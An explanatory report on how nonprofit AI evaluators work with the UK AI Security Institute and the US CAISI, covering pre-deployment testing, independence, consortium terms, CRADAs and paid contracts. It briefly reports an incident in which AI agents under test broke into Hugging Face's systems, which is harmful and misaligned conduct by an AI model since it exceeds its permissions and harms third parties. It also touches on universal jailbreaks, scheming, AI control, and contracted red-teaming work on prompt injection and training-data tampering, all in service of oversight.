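# How nonprofit AI evaluators work with government AI security institutes

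## The two kinds of body and why they work together

AI evaluation means testing what AI models can do, how they behave and whether their safeguards hold. Developers, the companies that build advanced models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), test their own models and let a small number of outsiders test them too. Some of these outsiders are nonprofit evaluators, which test models or review developers' safety claims. Others are government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

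The nonprofits and the institutes developed over the same few years, look for many of the same dangers and rely on the same handful of companies for models to test. They also need each other, because a government institute can ask an intelligence agency what hostile states already know, and a nonprofit can publish an alarming result without a minister's approval.

### Pre-deployment testing

Much of the work the two share is pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its developer releases it. The developer typically gives the evaluator remote access to a near-final version of the model without handing over its files. The evaluator gives the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, answering hard questions in virology or finishing a long piece of software engineering. It may also red-team the model, which means deliberately attacking its safeguards to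 find out how they fail. The evaluator reports the results to the developer, who can fix any problems and decides whether to release the model.

In this work, UK AISI's testers measured how long they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

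In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of "only a handful" of organisations with access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release, according to the official record of Parliament (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Pre-deployment testing cannot by itself stop the release of a harmful model. In a Commons exchange in May 2026, recorded in Hansard, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Even if testers had foreseen this, only the developer could have withheld the model.

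Another objection is that testing a finished model can come too late. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, an evaluator based in London, argued that September that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It wants "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the developer with an employee's access. Apollo Research might well be hired to do that work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, though that interest does not affect whether its point about timing is correct.

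### The evaluators outside government

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the nonprofit that appears most often in dealings with governments. It studies advanced AI agents to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. For most of its history it measured what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. More recently it has also studied whether agents might act in ways no human intended, and whether anyone would notice. Donations provide most of its funding. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

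Apollo Research was also a nonprofit until 2026, operating under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends its legal status to a project. It specialises in scheming, the possibility that a model pursues goals of its own while hiding them from the people who oversee it. In *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC*, Apollo Research (2026) announced on 20 January that it was spinning off into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the owners' returns. It made the change because demand for its evaluations was growing and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. The new company raised a first round of venture investment and began building monitoring products for AI agents. It reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", independent of the company and its funders, who may put the mission above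 other considerations. Apollo therefore counts as a nonprofit evaluator only in its dealings with governments before 2026.

Four other organisations, all set up as nonprofits, complete the main group:

- FAR.AI, a research group in Berkeley, California, red-teams the safeguards of leading models.
- Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, works on "AI control", methods for keeping an AI system in check even if it is trying to get round its overseers.
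- SecureBio works on preventing engineered pandemics and writes tests of how far models could help someone handle dangerous viruses.
- RAND is a much older and larger research institute with a long history of work for the US government, and evaluation is a small part of what it does.

Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) and Gray Swan are companies, which makes them useful comparisons for the nonprofits. Irregular tests models' hacking abilities, and Gray Swan runs contests in which members of the public try to break models. If a government gives a company and a nonprofit the same terms, the nonprofit probably didn't get those terms because it is a nonprofit.

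### The government institutes

Both governments have renamed their institutes, the United States twice, and the British one has also changed departments.

| Date | Country | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | UK | Government announces the Foundation Model Taskforce |
| September 2023 | UK | Taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| November 2023 | UK | Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |
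| November 2023 | US | Government announces the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| 14 February 2025 | UK | AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | US | US AISI becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| July 2026 | UK | Government announces the institute's move from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to the Cabinet Office |
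| Autumn 2026 | US | CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

The 2025 name changes had different motives. Kyle (2025), then the UK technology secretary, told the chair of a Commons committee that "Security" better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The US renaming was more of a change in direction. The Commerce Department called the new centre "pro-innovation", and the Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quoted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, attacking "censorship and regulations" carried out in the name of national security. Still, the tasks the department gave CAISI that June included making agreements with developers and testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

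UK AISI sat in DSIT until the summer of 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, shared out that department's functions. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office. Two days later the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* placed it more exactly, in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. (The institute's own website went on naming DSIT as its parent for months afterwards.)

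The AI Security Institute says its purpose is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests models before and after release, advises ministers and allied governments, and funds outside research. It has more than 100 technical staff, and in December 2025 the government called its testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body. By November 2026 it had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in that role.

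CAISI belongs to NIST, the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI. The centre makes voluntary agreements with "developers and evaluators", so working with outside testers is part of its formal mission. It leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities and assesses foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors. It is also responsible for guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, a task that UK AISI does not include in the description of its own work.

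#### Powers

Neither institute appears able to compel a developer to submit a model. CAISI clearly cannot, because NIST is not a regulator and the centre's mission provides only for voluntary agreements. The evidence for UK AISI is less direct. After Burnham warned a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that AI might outrun human control, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out his response: he had "asked" the companies to be transparent and was "offering" them the institute's expertise for independent evaluation. This wording suggests that the government could not order a test. Pressure for stronger rules is growing. Dodds raised mandatory vetting in the Commons in May, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute that October as "treading a delicate path" amid louder calls for regulation.

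#### Budgets

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its UK counterpart, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In mid-2026, UK AISI put its own funding at £66 million a financial year, or roughly $85 million to $90 million at recent exchange rates, which would make CAISI's budget slightly less than one-eighth of UK AISI's.

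The gap will probably widen. The British government promised UK AISI an additional £120 million on 24 October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AFP did not say what period the money covers, so it cannot be added to the annual figure. Over four years it would mean £30 million a year, and over two years £60 million. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion and can award over £15 million in research grants. Those grants, though spread over several years, total about twice CAISI's entire annual budget.

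### What each side has that the other lacks

Classified knowledge is a government's clearest contribution. If a model explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a tester can judge how much harm the explanation could do only by knowing what is already public, what hostile groups have tried and where they got stuck. States keep part of that secret. The AI minister told Parliament that UK AISI works with the national security community (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), and in mid-2026 the institute's interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. CAISI coordinates with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. Its own evaluations are unclassified, so it has to draw on those partners for anything secret.

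Governments can also convene large groups. The consortium that NIST set up in 2024 to advise on measuring AI safety started with about 200 members and grew to about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. METR is a member, but a nonprofit of its size probably could not assemble such a group by invitation.

Government institutes also bring public authority to their warnings. METR has long warned in public that humanity could lose control of AI systems, but it does not have a prime minister reading out its warnings. UK AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Burnham at the end of November 2026, and on 30 November he read their conclusion to the parliamentary committee. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI might outgrow people's ability to supervise and restrain it. According to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could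 outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, he also cited the letter as evidence that AI companies were getting closer to systems that improve themselves without human involvement.

In return, the nonprofits are usually said to offer specialist staff, speed and freedom to speak. The staffing argument is weaker than it sounds in Britain, where UK AISI has hired senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and few nonprofits could match it in numbers. METR's advantage there is that it has spent years on one family of questions about AI agents. CAISI has a fraction of UK AISI's money and has lost staff, so outside specialists have more to add.

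Speed is harder to compare, because neither nonprofits nor government institutes publish figures such as the number of days from receiving a model to reporting on it. A nonprofit should be quicker, since it can start a project without a public tender or a minister's approval. UK AISI evidently sees slowness as a risk of being part of government, because it says it built itself "like a startup" to avoid it.

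The case for nonprofit evaluators is strongest on freedom to speak. METR's stated mission is to discover and publish evidence, and no minister can order it to stop publishing. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on AI systems in 2026, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The British government stressed that UK AISI's first big public report, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, was not meant to make policy recommendations.

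### Four kinds of independence

A government institute or a nonprofit evaluator can be "independent" in at least four ways, though people often use the word as if it described a single property. An organisation can be independent in one of these ways and not in the others.

An evaluator is financially independent if nobody with a stake in its findings can hurt it by withdrawing funds. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept a large amount of free usage of their models, which it would otherwise have to buy. It also lists UK AISI among its funders.

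An evaluator has independent access to a model if it can examine the model without relying on the goodwill of someone who might dislike the result. Hardly any evaluators have such access. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promoted the work of outside evaluation firms, but the Associated Press noted that the companies can limit those firms' access and do without their evaluations.

Staff can make an evaluator dependent even when no money changes hands. An evaluator's staff are independent when their past jobs, the jobs they hope to get and their shareholdings do not bias their judgement. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she became UK AISI's chief technology officer. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her next post there. People with careers like hers bring an institute knowledge that is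 hard to get otherwise, but the institute then tests the products of its senior staff's former colleagues.

An evaluator has independence in publication when it decides for itself what to release, when and in what words. The directors' letter of November 2026 was as blunt as any warning a nonprofit has issued, but the institute did not decide alone to release it. 10 Downing Street announced that the Prime Minister had asked for it to be published that afternoon.

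## Agreements without payment: consortium membership, research agreements and memoranda

An evaluator and a government institute can work together without either paying the other. Membership of a large consortium involves the least commitment. A memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intended cooperation, commits the two sides a little more. Another arrangement is technical assistance, meaning expert help with a defined problem. The most extensive arrangement is the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a US contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party do research together.

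These labels are only a rough guide. American consortium members also sign a CRADA, and some "technical assistance" turns out to be paid work.

### Joining the NIST consortium

NIST called for members of its consortium, then named the AI Safety Institute Consortium, on 2 November 2023 in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal. Letters of interest were due by 15 January 2024, and NIST received more than 600. It had admitted about 200 organisations by 8 February 2024, when Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, announced the consortium. NIST later admitted more applicants from that first round, but even then the consortium had fewer than half as many members as applicants. NIST was still refusing new letters in June 2025, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023).

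The first membership list from NIST (2024) included Apollo Research, Anthropic, Amazon, Apple and Bank of America. An evaluator therefore belonged to the same consortium as a developer whose models it might test and companies that mostly just use AI.

NIST reopened the consortium to new members in May 2026. Applicants submit a letter describing the role they want, the expertise they offer and the tools or data they would use. NIST estimates that the online form takes about five minutes. It vets the applicants and selects from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Successful applicants sign the consortium's CRADA, or a separate agreement if the law doesn't let them sign one. Each organisation must also name everyone who will take part, even people who only help informally, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*.

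Consortium members contribute staff time, data, models, software or meeting space. NIST runs the groups and uses their work in its own programmes. The consortium agreement specifies who owns the results. NIST posted the agreement publicly in 2024, but by October 2026 it said it would give the template to "qualifying applicants".

#### What the working groups produced

NIST promised at the start that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". In May 2026, FedScoop reported that nobody had publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. The working groups may still have done useful work in private, but outsiders can't tell which ones have been active. NIST now promises its members, but not the public, a complete list of the consortium's activities, with their goals and outcomes.

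The consortium still exists, but its purpose has changed. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and gave it six task groups. One is preparing early drafts of standards for testing AI systems, which NIST will pass to private standards bodies. Another is looking for gaps in evaluation methods. A third, on chemical and biological security, existed in the old consortium and is restarting. The other three cover the labelling of AI risks, documentation templates, and weaknesses in language models, the last with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm.

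In July NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026", which suggests that little had been happening before. On 20 October it was still inviting applications and had rewritten the invitation to focus on "super intelligence". The invitation shows that NIST was recruiting, but it doesn't show whether the task groups were meeting.

#### What a member can say and what it gains

Existing members didn't have to reapply in 2026, but they faced new terms. NIST (2026) wrote in its formal notice that members "may be asked" to sign amendments, but wrote in a press release the same day that they must. The amended agreement limits what a member can say publicly about the consortium to a short statement that NIST wrote. NIST warns that it will "take appropriate action" against members who say more. It also asks members to submit drafts of opinion articles and other outside pieces for clearance.

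The scope of the clearance rule is unclear. The limit on public statements covers what members say about the consortium, so on a narrow reading an evaluator could publish its own test of a model without clearance. But NIST's guidance on outside pieces doesn't state that exception, and a cautious lawyer might advise a member to seek clearance first.

The approved statement also includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". An evaluator that joins therefore shouldn't expect the consortium to bring it unreleased models to test. It can hope to influence standards. If a task group adopts the evaluator's method for measuring a dangerous ability, and a standards body then takes up the draft, other testers may use that method for years. The benefit is real but distant, and the evaluator shares the drafting with companies that have a commercial interest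 in the outcome.

### Memoranda of understanding

A memorandum has fewer partners than a consortium, usually two. The heads of both organisations normally sign it. It sets out the subjects the organisations plan to work on and often names a contact at each. Most memoranda aren't legally binding, so either party can usually withdraw, and neither can sue if the other does nothing. Terms on ownership of results and protection of secrets generally need to be binding, either through a clause in the memorandum or through a separate agreement.

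The nearest well-known American examples are the agreements US AISI announced in 2024 with two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expected the institute to "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment", according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

Under such an agreement, a developer can give the institute access to its own models, which a nonprofit evaluator can't do. The evaluator can offer test methods, staff time and early access to its findings, and in return it might get regular meetings, comments on its methods or an introduction to a developer. The institute can't promise the evaluator access to a developer's model unless the developer agrees. A memorandum is therefore mostly useful to an evaluator as a first step towards an agreement with firmer terms.

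### Technical assistance

Evaluators can give technical assistance without payment or an agreement, as METR did when it sent written comments on American draft guidance. In June 2024 it responded to NIST's draft profile of the risks of generative AI. That September it sent US AISI suggestions on a draft about the misuse of powerful models, asking for fuller guidance on safeguards and on capability elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model can give. METR published both responses, so it kept control of its text and had nothing to keep confidential.

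Anyone can comment on a public draft in this way, though the agency can ignore free advice. A formal partnership should give an evaluator something it couldn't get by sending a letter, such as access to unpublished work or a say before the draft is written.

The European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, uses the term "technical assistance" for work it pays for. In 2025 it prepared a €9.08 million tender for help assessing those models. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* described six lots, five of them for specific risks, including cyber-attacks and loss of control. The contractors would run workshops on how harm might occur, build evaluation tools, write a standard risk assessment procedure and monitor the risks afterwards. FAR.AI won the lead role on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In *FAR.AI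 Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it promised the office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models.

The phrase "provides technical assistance" to a public body can mean that an evaluator sent a few comments or that it took on a contract lasting years. A contract is a much greater commitment than the phrase suggests. The contractor owes the client particular pieces of work, and the contract normally specifies who owns them, what stays confidential and how either side can end the arrangement.

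### How a CRADA works

Section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code allows federal agencies to let the directors of their laboratories make CRADAs, according to the official text in GovInfo's *Cooperative research and development agreements*. The laboratory may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, "but not funds to non-Federal parties", as the statute's definition says in CustomsMobile's copy. The outside party may contribute the same kinds of resources as well as money.

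A CRADA at NIST has traditionally begun with the researchers who would do the work, according to an archived NIST web page from 2008. An evaluator therefore first needs a NIST researcher who is willing to work with it. The project must then fit NIST's mission and create no conflict of interest for the agency or its research staff, according to NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), a page updated in September 2025. NIST must approve the agreement before work starts, and its Technology Partnerships Office administers it.

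The two sides next settle what each will contribute. They can do the research at NIST, at the partner's premises or at both. The partner may pay some or all of NIST's costs, but NIST can't pay any of the partner's. An older NIST model agreement (2009) requires the partner to pay for its own team's travel.

A template from NIST (2018) sets detailed rules on property. Equipment that NIST buys with the partner's money belongs to NIST. Equipment that one side lends the other still belongs to the lender, who bears the cost and risk of getting it back. NIST must return or destroy any material the partner supplied unless the two agree otherwise in writing. This clause could matter a great deal to an evaluator that lent NIST a private set of test questions, because questions that leak into a model's training data are no longer much use as a test.

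Each party may own the inventions of its own employees. The partner also gets the first option to license, on reasonable commercial terms, anything that NIST's researchers invent during the project, alone or with the partner. Any resulting commercial product must be substantially manufactured in the United States. Congress and NIST evidently had industrial research in mind. An evaluator's main products are test methods and findings, so the licence option will often be worth little to it.

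The confidentiality rules are likely to matter more. NIST may protect the partner's proprietary information, and information the project generates, from disclosure for up to five years. A finding kept secret for that long would come far too late to warn anyone about the model it concerned, because many generations of models would have followed. But protection is optional, so an evaluator that wants to publish can try to negotiate narrower terms before it signs.

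A CRADA ends when its term expires or when it is terminated early, and the 2018 template provides for both.

The ban on federal money prevents a nonprofit evaluator from coming to depend on NIST's money through a CRADA, which protects one of the four kinds of independence. But the evaluator must pay its own researchers, so the arrangement suits organisations with generous donors or commercial income. An agency that wants to pay for the work has to use a separate contract or grant.

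Consortium members and partners in two-party projects can both sign CRADAs, but their commitments can differ greatly. In March 2026 CAISI signed a CRADA with the nonprofit OpenMined to research ways of testing AI systems while keeping the underlying data private, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). A consortium member also signs a CRADA, but may do little more than attend meetings. To judge how much a partner has taken on, a reader needs the description of the work as well as the type of agreement.

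### METR's ties to public bodies

METR has several of these ties. Its home page says in one sentence that it is part of the NIST consortium, is "partnering with" the AI Security Institute and provides technical assistance to the European AI Office. These three ties differ a good deal, though the sentence makes them sound alike. METR also belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force.

METR's consortium membership has the clearest legal basis, since NIST requires every member to sign a CRADA or an equivalent agreement. METR doesn't say which task groups it has joined or what it has contributed. In November 2026 its website still used the consortium's old name, so the site doesn't show whether METR accepted the amended terms.

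METR's European agreement is a paid contract. METR says the contract provides a small part of its income and supports the AI Office's methods for assessing loss of control. One lot of the office's 2025 tender covered the same subject and was worth €1.8 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the LessWrong forum. METR doesn't link its contract to that tender or give its value, so the figure only shows what the office was prepared to pay for such work.

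METR's relationship with UK AISI is the hardest to define. The institute also funds METR, so the relationship isn't unpaid either. The word "partnering" on METR's "About" page could mean a grant, joint research or regular conversation, and the page gives no sum, project or end date. The one visible technical link is that METR built Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of agent tests, on Inspect AI, an open-source testing framework that UK AISI created. But anyone may use Inspect, so METR would not have needed a partnership to do this.

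METR may have good reasons for saying so little. Its confidentiality policy covers policy work and funding as well as access to models, and sorts information into six levels from public to "internally siloed", as METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains. A government partner may also ask for discretion. Even so, a name on a list of partners can lend an evaluator official standing, and lend an institute outside credibility, when neither has promised to do anything. A few questions help to find out whether there is more behind it:

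- What did the two sides sign? METR names no document behind its partnership with UK AISI.
- What must each side deliver, and by when? Even for the OpenMined agreement, NIST announced the subject and the software but no deadlines or staffing.
- Does money change hands, and in which direction? METR discloses that both UK AISI and the European AI Office pay it, though not how much.
- Who may describe the work in public? Members of the NIST consortium have to use NIST's wording.
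- What would stop if the partnership ended tomorrow? If METR left the consortium, it would lose any place it has in the task groups, but it could still comment on NIST's public drafts as it did in 2024.

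## Paid work: government contracts and grants

An institute that needs specific work by a set date usually has to pay for it. Under a contract, the institute specifies the work and the supplier delivers it, while a grant supports a project that the applicant has proposed. UK AISI uses both, on a scale that CAISI could hardly match. In July 2025, UK AISI's parent department signed a £5 million contract with one nonprofit, equal to about two-thirds of CAISI's annual budget.

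The British government publishes contract notices on two websites, Contracts Finder and Find a Tender, sometimes with a redacted copy of the contract. UK AISI's notices came from DSIT, which bought on its behalf.

### Stating the need and finding suppliers

A purchase starts when DSIT describes something UK AISI lacks. In *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, for example, DSIT sought a supplier to develop the institute's tests of language models in "dual use" chemistry and biology, meaning knowledge that can be used for both peaceful research and weapons.

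DSIT made a much wider request in January 2025. Its *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) described a planned agreement with several suppliers, worth an estimated £19.5 million over three years. DSIT wanted evaluations, computer code and studies with human participants, on subjects including chemistry and biology, hacking, red teaming, criminal misuse, persuasion and autonomous systems. It invited interested organisations to an online meeting that February, with a session on how to sell to the institute.

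Suppliers would have to hold Cyber Essentials certification, a government-backed standard for basic computer security, and protect material that the government classes as official-sensitive. A small nonprofit would have to pay for this before it earned anything. DSIT also stressed that it had no obligation to go ahead, so the £19.5 million is the amount UK AISI hoped to spend rather than a record of actual spending.

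UK AISI used an existing "dynamic purchasing system" for AI (RM6200) for many of its contracts. This is an electronic list of approved suppliers, which new suppliers can apply to join at any time. A department sends its requirement to suppliers on the list, compares their bids and places an order, known as a call-off, with the winner. The general terms already exist, so the order form only has to cover the details of the job. DSIT's *Order Form* for RAND Europe is one example.

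### The £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit with American and British arms, works on many subjects besides AI. On 1 July 2025 DSIT signed a contract with the British arm for research and evaluations on the cyber and autonomous capabilities of AI models, meaning their ability to hack and to carry out long tasks without human help. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), 18 organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized.

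On the official form, DSIT classed this as an award "without prior publication of a call for competition", although 18 suppliers competed for it. DSIT explained that it had used RM6200, so it didn't have to advertise to the whole market. Searching for that phrase to count uncompetitive awards will therefore produce too high a total.

#### How DSIT scored the bids

DSIT gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%. Social value means wider benefits to society, such as training or local jobs. DSIT hasn't published the bidders' marks, so the marks in this example are invented:

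| Criterion | Weight | Bid A: mark | Bid A: points | Bid B: mark | Bid B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 70% | 85 | 59.5 | 70 | 49 |
| Price | 20% | 60 | 12 | 100 | 20 |
| Social value | 10% | 80 | 8 | 70 | 7 |
| Total | 100% | | 79.5 | | 76 |

Bid A wins although it costs more. Under a common scoring method, the cheapest bid gets 100 for price, and every other bid gets the lowest price divided by its own price, times 100. If DSIT used that method, bid A's price mark of 60 would mean that it cost about two-thirds more than bid B. Bid B would have needed a quality mark above 75 to win.

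Weights like these suit specialist evaluators, because one extra mark for quality counts as much as three and a half extra marks for price. They also leave a lot to the judgement of the officials who mark quality.

#### Why the value doubled

DSIT first estimated the contract at £2.5 million but signed it at £5 million. Both figures appear in the notice it published two days after signing, so the increase wasn't a later amendment. DSIT gave no reason for the increase. UK AISI may have added work or lengthened the term while choosing a supplier, but the published figures can't confirm either.

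#### Who does the work

DSIT named Rethink Priorities UK as the only contractor and listed no subcontractors, but this doesn't establish who writes the tests. DSIT's *Order Form* (2024) for an earlier UK AISI contract lists Crystal Peak as Rethink Priorities' key subcontractor.

Rethink Priorities also acts as a fiscal sponsor for other groups. It hires their staff, handles their contracts and sends their invoices for a fee that typically starts at 14%, according to its *Special Projects*. Apollo Research and Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, once used this service. A contract in Rethink Priorities' name could therefore pay for the work of a team with its own name and leaders.

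Rethink Priorities doesn't mention the UK AISI contracts in its account of the service, and no public document links the £5 million to a sponsored group, so it is unknown whether Rethink Priorities passes any of the money on. This matters for independence because outsiders can't check people for conflicts of interest without knowing their names.

#### An earlier contract and its break clause

The contract that named Crystal Peak was for "capture the flag" tests, in which a model must break into a practice computer system and find hidden text. DSIT (2025) gave its value as £545,000. (The order form also lists £817,500, which DSIT used to calculate liability.) UK AISI required weekly meetings, especially in the early stages. The supplier missing two agreed deliverables in a month counted as a critical failure.

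Delays in contracting pushed the work towards the end of the government's financial year. DSIT didn't yet have a confirmed budget for the next year, so it added a break clause. This let either side give a month's notice from 28 February 2025 and end the contract on 31 March. A nonprofit that had hired people for the project would have had one month to find other money to pay them.

The contract continued, and DSIT later gave its end date as 30 September 2025, almost four months after the original expiry date. DSIT published the award notice on 2 October, ten months after awarding the contract and two days after the work was due to finish.

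### Direct awards

DSIT often made direct awards in UK AISI's first months and used competition later. A direct award is a public contract that goes to a chosen supplier without competition. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, received one in early 2024 for cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice. It was initially worth £195,434.

In *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024), DSIT justified its direct award to Pattern Labs under Regulation 32 of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which allowed such awards when "competition is absent for technical reasons". DSIT stated that only Pattern Labs could supply the service, but it didn't explain the technical reasons.

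The claim is believable for early 2024, when few people had experience writing hacking tests for AI models. But DSIT made the same claim about other suppliers. Six days after the Pattern Labs notice, DSIT cited the same regulation in *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024) to award Rethink Priorities £155,011.76, again claiming that nobody else could do the work. In an earlier notice on Find a Tender, it cited the "unique capability" of the security company Trail of Bits to justify awarding the firm £406,100 for evaluations of cyber capabilities.

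Each supplier may have been unique in some narrow respect, but by the summer of 2024 DSIT was collecting bids for similar work through RM6200, and a year later 18 suppliers bid for one contract. Either the market grew very fast or DSIT had defined its early needs so narrowly that only one supplier fitted. There is also no sign in the awards that nonprofit status helped, since DSIT treated a company and a nonprofit the same way on the same ground.

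On 8 April 2024, less than three weeks before the Pattern Labs contract was due to end, DSIT (2024) amended the notice to show a new end date and a value of £293,151, exactly 50% more than the original price. The 2015 regulations capped some kinds of price increase at 50% when a buyer gave extra work to an existing supplier without a new competition. DSIT didn't cite that rule, but it appears to have raised the price to the limit.

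#### One contract or two?

In October 2024 DSIT published two notices about Pattern Labs. Their details suggest two separate contracts rather than one contract and a correction, although the values are almost identical (£459,000 and £459,875) and both ran from 17 September 2024 to 16 June 2025.

In its £459,000 contract, *Accessible Cyber Attacks Evaluations and Research* (2024), DSIT asked for a plan covering the model abilities that would most increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, a set of test questions for those abilities, and advice on how to use the questions. Bids closed on 5 June.

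The £459,875 contract has its own procurement reference, and its bids closed a day later. The tender-tracking site BidStats has a copy of the notice, *AI Specific Attacks and Safeguards*, with a separate redacted contract attached. For this contract, DSIT (2024) wanted new ways of attacking AI models, defences against those attacks, and lists of harmful requests that a model should refuse.

Under this second agreement, quoted in part by the trade news site PublicTechnology, Pattern Labs would spend the first month planning the work with UK AISI's safeguards researchers. It would then deliver attacks, code and data continuously for five months, with a possible three-month extension, and meet an institute researcher every week. This is closer to joining a client's research team than to carrying out an outside audit. The attacks included "prompt injection", which means slipping instructions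 into the text a model reads, and tampering with its training data.

The two suppliers' known contracts compare as follows:

| Start or signing | Supplier | Work | Value | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Pattern Labs (company) | Cyber evaluation, safeguards analysis and advice | £195,434, later £293,151 | Direct award |
| February 2024 | Rethink Priorities (nonprofit) | Sets of test tasks | £155,012 | Direct award |
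| September 2024 | Pattern Labs | Cyber misuse evaluations | £459,000 | Call-off |
| September 2024 | Pattern Labs | Attacks and safeguards | £459,875 | Call-off |
| December 2024 | Rethink Priorities | Capture-the-flag tests | £545,000 | Call-off |
| July 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | Cyber and autonomy research and evaluations | £5,000,000 | Call-off |

These come to about £1.2 million for the company and £5.7 million for the nonprofit. The official labels are not reliable enough to calculate UK AISI's total spending on nonprofits. Contracts Finder has a box for voluntary and community organisations and social enterprises, and DSIT entered "no" for Rethink Priorities. DSIT also classed Pattern Labs as a small or medium-sized business in one website's record of a contract but not in the other's.

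### What suppliers can keep, reuse and publish

Contract terms, unlike prices and dates, show how much freedom a supplier has once it signs, and DSIT has released some of them. One detailed example is DSIT's *The Short Form Contract* (2023), a two-month agreement with the company Advai that began in September 2023.

DSIT owns everything new that Advai creates under the contract. Advai keeps what it owned before, but gives DSIT a permanent, free licence to use it with the new work. In return, Advai may reuse the new work for free, including for profit.

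The company Faculty accepted a tighter rule in December 2024. DSIT's *Order Form* (2024) for Faculty gives UK AISI ownership of the results and Faculty a perpetual licence to use them. But Faculty must tell the institute before each reuse, and the institute can refuse with reasonable justification. An evaluator on the same terms would have to check with the institute before running a test it built under the contract on another developer's model.

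Governments have a fair reason to want this control, because test questions lose their value if they leak into training data. But the same clause could stop a nonprofit from sharing a useful test with the rest of the field.

Under the Advai contract, each side must protect the other's confidential information and needs written consent to disclose it outside the purposes of the contract. This includes anything the recipient "ought reasonably" to consider confidential, even if it isn't marked. Advai must also comply with the Official Secrets Acts, the British laws against disclosing certain government information.

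The contract's definition of "Government Data" includes data that the supplier must generate for the department, which could cover test results. DSIT can require the supplier to erase its copies, except for data that the supplier owns, holds under a licence or must keep by law. A supplier with an alarming result would therefore need to check who owned the result, whether it was confidential and whether the supplier could keep the evidence. Agreeing a right to publish before starting work would be much safer.

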